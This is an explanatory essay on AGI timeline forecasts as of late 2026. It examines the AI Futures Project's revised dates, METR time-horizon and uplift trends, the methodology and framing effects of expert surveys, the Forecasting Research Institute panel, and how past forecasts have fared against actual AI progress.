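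Redwood Research had little confidence in extending the trend that far and gave reasons why progress might be slower or faster. Growth in computing power will probably slow near the end of the period, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending forever. But horizons might grow faster than exponentially as systems become more general. A person who can manage a three-month project can usually manage a six-month one, so going from three months to six may take less new skill than going from three minutes to six. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doubling time.

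Small changes in the doubling time can shift the date by months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 2,000-hour horizon is 17 months away, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer, the 2,000-hour horizon is 29 months away. It is hard to tell these curves apart with the data so far. Long tasks may also be harder to train on, because a company can't reward success at a year-long project until it knows whether the project succeeded.

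The bigger weakness is that nobody knows which horizon would amount to AGI. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon on software tasks could still be unable to judge a philosophical argument or check an architect's drawing. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered a narrower target, AI good enough that a company would sooner fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and said it wasn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds even to that. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will become faster than exponential, and that the predicted dates vary vastly depending on the answer.

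They therefore switched to a trend in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how fast (uplift − 1) doubles, subtracting 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, (uplift − 1) is 0.5, and two doublings raise it to 2, which makes engineers three times as fast. Uplift is closer than a benchmark to what these forecasters care about, but it is hard to measure, and much of the data comes from staff who report how much faster they feel.

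### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead work at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The group has revised its forecasts several times this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's timelines shortened only slightly in August but changed sharply in November.

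In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. TED-AI is a higher standard than AGI as defined here, because it requires beating the best people in each field.

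All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development significantly. Previously, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

A METR report on Anthropic influenced them most. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

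They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each extra point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
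| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

They also used Davidson's simple model, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving itself through software alone. That would put SAR in 2027 as well.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend recent figures on how much AI is helping AI companies. If staff overestimate the help they get, several of the dates are too early. But several methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

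The February date deserves the least weight. Very few runs of the earlier model had reached 1.7 by November, so the date depends on settings that the model's makers had considered extreme. When they also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They were still unsure why the model had been wrong, and until it is repaired it is a poor guide to the pace of future progress.

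Other forecasters changed their estimates in the same month. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive work people can typically do. This is close to AGI as defined here and well short of TED-AI, so Legg can give it a higher probability than the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI without expecting faster progress.

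### How much of this comes from the bounds

We can see what the bounds contribute by making a forecast from them alone. The largest known training run used nearly 10^27 FLOP and didn't produce AGI. Methods have become about three times more efficient each year since 2020, or 729 times over six years, so that run was equivalent to about 7×10^29 FLOP with the 2020 methods Cotra's estimates assume. We use this as the lower bound and her evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, as the upper bound. The upper bound is shaky because evolution may have been very lucky, but it is good enough for this exercise.

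The two bounds are about eleven factors of ten apart. If we know nothing else, we might treat AGI as equally likely to arrive within each factor of ten, which gives each about a 9% chance. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so AGI has about a 9% chance of arriving in each year that this growth lasts. Suppose it lasts until the end of 2030 and then slows to 1.5 times a year because companies can't keep raising their spending. The forecast is then a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, 50% by 2039 and 90% by 2064.

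That puts 37 years between the 10% and 90% dates. Cotra's forecast was even wider, with almost 70 years between the 10% and 80% dates. The bounds rule out very little, and most of the timing comes from assumptions about growth. The bounds also don't justify spreading the probability evenly over factors of ten. Someone who thinks AGI needs a specific missing idea could reasonably put much less probability on the next few factors of ten.

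To get from a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 to Legg's 65%, a forecaster needs evidence about 17 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The AI Futures Project's range of 35% to 65% requires a factor of between 5 and 17, and strictly somewhat more, because TED-AI is harder to reach than AGI. Almost all of that evidence has to come from trends. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews the main evidence, including growth in AI companies' revenue, METR's graph, a jump in capabilities and the first signs of AI building itself. It also covers AI's continuing difficulty running a business and four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

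Rapid growth in horizons and uplift is what we would expect to see if AGI were a year away. But we might also see most of it if AI were about to automate programming and mathematics and then take another decade to automate work that nobody can check automatically. A factor of 5 seems defensible, because earlier periods of optimism about AI had no trend comparable to a horizon that doubles every few months. A factor of 17 requires more confidence that success in software will carry over to everything else.

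*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI against which to calibrate its methods, so no one can check how accurate such forecasts usually are. The paper treats the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They are only partly independent, since people who answer surveys and trade in markets read about the same AI models and the same METR graph. When several groups move to earlier dates in the same month, some of them are probably responding to the same few measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had relied on different ones.

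## What expert surveys found, and how the forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who study AI timelines closely. Surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom have thought much less about the question. The table lists the main surveys since 2012.

| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | 10% year | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
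| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 conference-goers, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors | A machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 authors from the same two conferences | Machines together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | — | 2060 |
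| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2029 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2039 (25%, if before 2100) | 2050 (if before 2100) |

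AI Impacts also surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The full title of the paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarizes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One of the survey's forecasts, about mathematics, has already been tested.

The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the expected wait got shorter. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put it at 37 years, down from 45, using a preliminary date of 2059 that was later revised to 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the next survey, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. People should revise their forecasts after a surprise, but a change that large suggests that the 2022 forecast had little to do with what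 language models could already do.

### From three answers to a curve

Müller and Bostrom's dates are the medians of what people wrote down. AI Impacts uses a longer calculation, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

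t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here t is the number of years since the survey, k sets the shape of the curve and θ sets how far it stretches into the future. In 2023, people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability gave median answers of 5 years for 10%, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. For someone who gave those three answers, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits well, since it reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

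For each calendar year, the researchers then average the probabilities from all the respondents' curves. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Three people who each give a 50% chance by 2047 produce the same headline date as three who give 5%, 50% and 95% by that year, so readers can't tell from the date alone whether the experts agree.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points exactly. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed.

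How the answers are averaged matters far more. If four people give an event a 1% chance by some year and a fifth gives it 96%, the mean is 20% and the median is 1%. Opinions about full automation of labour (FAOL) were spread roughly like this for 2040 and 2060, with most people near zero and a few very high. For 2080 and 2100 they split into two large groups, one near zero and the other near certainty.

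Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, weighting the two questions equally, reasoning that they concern nearly the same thing. The next table compares the results.

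| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published 50% year for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than in this reconstruction. The same survey can support a headline of 2047 or one of 2073, and neither is a mistake. Adamczewski was moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, but had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. Readers mostly see the earlier headline. Of the seven academic works he found that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

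He recommends quoting a range and showing how much people disagree. On the combined question, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%.

### The same question asked in different ways

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents when the probability would reach a given level ("When will there be a 50% chance?") and the other half how high it would be within a given number of years ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). A person with a settled view should give consistent answers either way. These are the median answers from 2023.

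| Milestone | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents asked to name a year for HLMI put the 50% point 20 years away, while those asked to name a probability put it 40 years away. After curve-fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from the first group and 34 from the second. The headline forecast of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of 2040 and 2057, and nothing in the survey shows which group to believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that such framing effects usually shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years within one definition, so this 17-year gap is a little larger than usual.

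The framing effect doesn't account for the change since 2022, because even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, and exceeded sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questions besides the wording of the definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before answering the FAOL question, people estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher could be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too.

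The second difference could explain much of the gap. Labour is fully automatable only when the occupation hardest to automate is, so someone who has just thought of that occupation has a late date in mind. "Every task" also includes the hardest task, but nobody asked the HLMI group to think of it. If they overlooked it, FAOL may be the more considered answer to a very strict question, and many HLMI answers may describe a machine that does most things, which is closer to AGI as defined here. Dwelling on the hardest job may also have made people too pessimistic. AI Impacts could investigate by asking some of the HLMI group, before they give a date, which task will be automated last.

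The 2023 survey also provided a third way to estimate a date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each estimate covers only one area, and the slowest area could take far longer than the median.

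### Who answers

The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15% in 2023 and 17% in 2022. The 2016 and 2019 surveys got about 20%, and Müller and Bostrom's got 31%. Low rates are normal for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and the rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

A low response rate matters if people who decline hold different views. For example, if respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, nonrespondents would have given it 30%, and the response rate is 15%, then the average for the whole group is 33%. AI Impacts paid respondents and revealed little about the survey's content beforehand, to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions. It then looked for differences between respondents and nonrespondents, and found none large enough to affect the results much. AI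 Impacts' *FAQ* attributes the survey's reputation to misunderstandings, and argues that the method is more robust than people think.

That defence seems right, since the sample probably represents the people who publish at these conferences. But only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey, but also that many of the forecasts may not have been well informed, because publishing a paper on image compression, for example, doesn't teach a researcher when machines will be able to do surgery.

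Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years on average, and those whose first degree was from North America expected it in 74. The 2022 and 2023 surveys found a difference in the same direction. The two groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences.

Surveys of narrower groups have a worse problem, because a person's timeline may be why they belong to the group. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety, so few of them become leaders in the field. The same applies to the 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents who had attended conferences about AGI.

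### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid some of these problems by asking a standing panel new questions every month or so. The panel includes AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Many of the questions are about the next year or two, so the institute can check the answers.

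In the eighth round of its survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

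The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which was given an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, with the overall chance passing 50% in about 2057. This is rough, because it multiplies medians from separate answers, but 2057 is a better figure than 2050 to compare with the other surveys.

The question is also about what a group of experts will agree on, and they could reach agreement some time after the system exists. The comment in *Nature* declaring that AGI is already here, and the replies to it, give some idea of how long people might argue. Such questions are also easy to misreport. In an early one, panellists predicted how the panel would later judge the speed of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported their answers as if they were probabilities. But someone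 who is certain that 30% of panellists will call progress rapid thinks there is no chance that most of them will. Readers spotted the error and the institute corrected its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured where the spread in the panel's forecasts comes from. About half comes from disagreement between experts, and half from the uncertainty each expert expresses. So the typical expert is very unsure, and would still be surprised by many colleagues' answers. The paper also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

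The panel changes its mind slowly. The institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Almost three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

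### Short-range forecasts against the results

We can't yet score forecasts of AGI in 2050, but we can compare what the same kinds of forecasters expected by now with what happened. Todd (2026) did this for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, included his own forecasts. The table gives the main comparisons.

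| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
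| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The same for the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd predicted faster progress on the two benchmarks than most people did, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well.

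Anthropic's November securities filing supports the revenue figures. The company reported $17 billion for the third quarter, a yearly rate of $68 billion.

When the eighth round opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at 3.1 hours. On METR's chart, most of the progress that the panel expected in eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

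The experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030, which doesn't fit well with their forecast for December. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December takes one doubling every seven months, but reaching eight hours by the end of 2030 would then take only one doubling every three years or so. The median expert apparently expected the trend to slow to a fifth of its speed right after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. METR's 27-hour horizon in November was for 50% reliability, or about 5.4 hours at 80% by the rough conversion used earlier. At the current pace, AI would pass eight hours early in 2027.

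Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and they probably apply to others. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the old one, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more points next year will predict far too little progress.

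These results shouldn't count as six independent failures, because a better model raises all the test scores at once and brings in more revenue, so a forecaster who underestimated the models would miss on every row. The rows are also mostly about mathematics and software, where AI has improved fastest. The forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

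### Thirty years that took two

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. (The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.) Todd counts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026, less than two years after the survey, as the first that AI has solved. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November.

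Researchers' forecasts hadn't been getting more accurate. In the 2023 survey, they put the same milestone 27 years away, in about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The date then moved back four years while AI was getting close to the milestone. Researchers in 2023 also expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or settle a famous problem. That gap would be right only if AI could have written a bestseller in 2006.

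The expert panel did little better. In 2025 its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

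A median date leaves room for an earlier arrival. If the chance is the same every year and adds up to 50% over thirty years, there is a 4.5% chance in the first two. Events given a 4.5% chance should happen about once in 22 times, so one such surprise proves little. This one is worse because nearly every miss in Todd's table is in the same direction as this one.

The error is also evidence about whether important ideas are missing. Many researchers presumably thought that a famous proof required a kind of creativity that language models lacked, and that supplying it would take a breakthrough or two. Larger models, more reinforcement learning and more time to think were enough. In this case, the idea experts thought was missing turned out not to be needed, or at least didn't take decades to find. Other obstacles they see may still be real.

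### When forecasts were too early

For most of AI's history, though, the best-known forecasts were too early. Alan Turing made one of the better ones in 1950, when he predicted that in about fifty years computers would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tried this with GPT-4, and people judged it to be human 54% of the time, so Turing's date was about 25 years too early.

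Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later. No program proved such a theorem until at least 1996, when one proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent" machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

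Less famous people were more cautious. In a rarely quoted survey from 1972, Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, asked 67 computer scientists when machines would show intelligence at the adult human level. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

The most systematic study of the older record is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 predictions of the date of human-level AI, from a collection covering 1950 to 2012. In more than a third, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were similar to everyone else's, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates hadn't yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and the data didn't support it.

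If experts and amateurs give the same answer in every decade, their answers probably don't depend much on the state of the field. Twenty years is a convenient prediction because it is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody has to explain the details. But the collection came mostly from public statements, and people who think AI is 150 years away seldom publish that view. Surveys include people who would otherwise have kept quiet, and survey answers have varied more. The expected wait was about 27 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 45 in 2016, 41 in 2019 and 24 in 2023. Some of that variation comes from changes in definitions and samples, and some from news about AI.

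Forecasters in the 1960s expected advances far too early, and those since about 2023 have expected them too late. A rule such as "experts are always too optimistic" would have worked well for decades and then failed badly. The early forecasts were about general intelligence and came from people who had seen a few programs solve puzzles, while the recent forecasts that failed were about particular tests and came from people who could have extrapolated from earlier results. Forecasters could therefore underestimate progress on the next benchmark and still expect AGI too early.

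### What a survey adds to the bounds

Evidence from the brain and from past failures leaves a very wide range of possible dates, and a survey of researchers might narrow it. Researchers know things that never get into papers, such as which approaches are working and which problems are nearly solved. If their forecasts draw on this knowledge, averaging thousands of them could give some indication of how many ideas are missing.

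The framing effects are strong evidence that the forecasts mostly don't rest on detailed knowledge of the obstacles. Respondents seem to make up much of the forecast as they answer. Someone with a definite obstacle in mind, and an estimate of how long it will take to overcome, has no reason to change the date by 17 years because a question gives probabilities and asks for years instead of giving years and asking for probabilities. The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is even harder to reconcile with detailed knowledge.

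The 2023 survey's forecast for HLMI, a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, is also close to the previous section's forecast from the bounds alone, which was 10% by the end of 2027 and 50% by 2039. The match is partly luck, because HLMI is a stricter milestone and different assumptions would have changed the forecast from the bounds. Still, a few lines of arithmetic came close to the combined judgement of more than a thousand experts, as we would expect if the experts had little to add about the remaining ideas.

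Forecasts that try to count ideas have fared no better. Among the AI timeline models that Grace and colleagues list, the one based on the number of research insights still needed has a median after the year 3000. Forecasters who rely on judgement at least respond to events, and their median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

Surveys are therefore most useful as a record of how uncertain the field is. Someone who is sure that AGI can't come before 2050, or that it will come by 2028, is claiming to know something that most researchers don't. They may be right, but they should be able to say what they know. The surveys also show that it isn't only a few enthusiasts who take early dates seriously. When people at machine learning conferences were asked about a 10-year period, they gave HLMI an average chance of 18%.

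Given the experts' recent mistakes, some correction towards earlier dates is reasonable. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take about five years to reach 97%, and they reached 94% in just over one. If the panel's AGI forecast is too slow by the same factor of four or more, its 24 years shrink to less than six, and AGI arrives by 2032. But a correction that large assumes that AI will outpace forecasts in nursing administration and architecture by as much as it did in competition mathematics. AGI on the panel's definition has to cover every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the slowest ones. The misses in Todd's table come from the fastest-moving kinds of work, and the panel was roughly right about the economy as a whole.

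The panel answered in spring 2026, before the year's main proofs and METR's November results, so its next forecast will probably put AGI earlier. The institute plans to keep the panel going for three years. By the end, it will know which members did well on the short-range questions and can check whether they expect AGI sooner than the rest.
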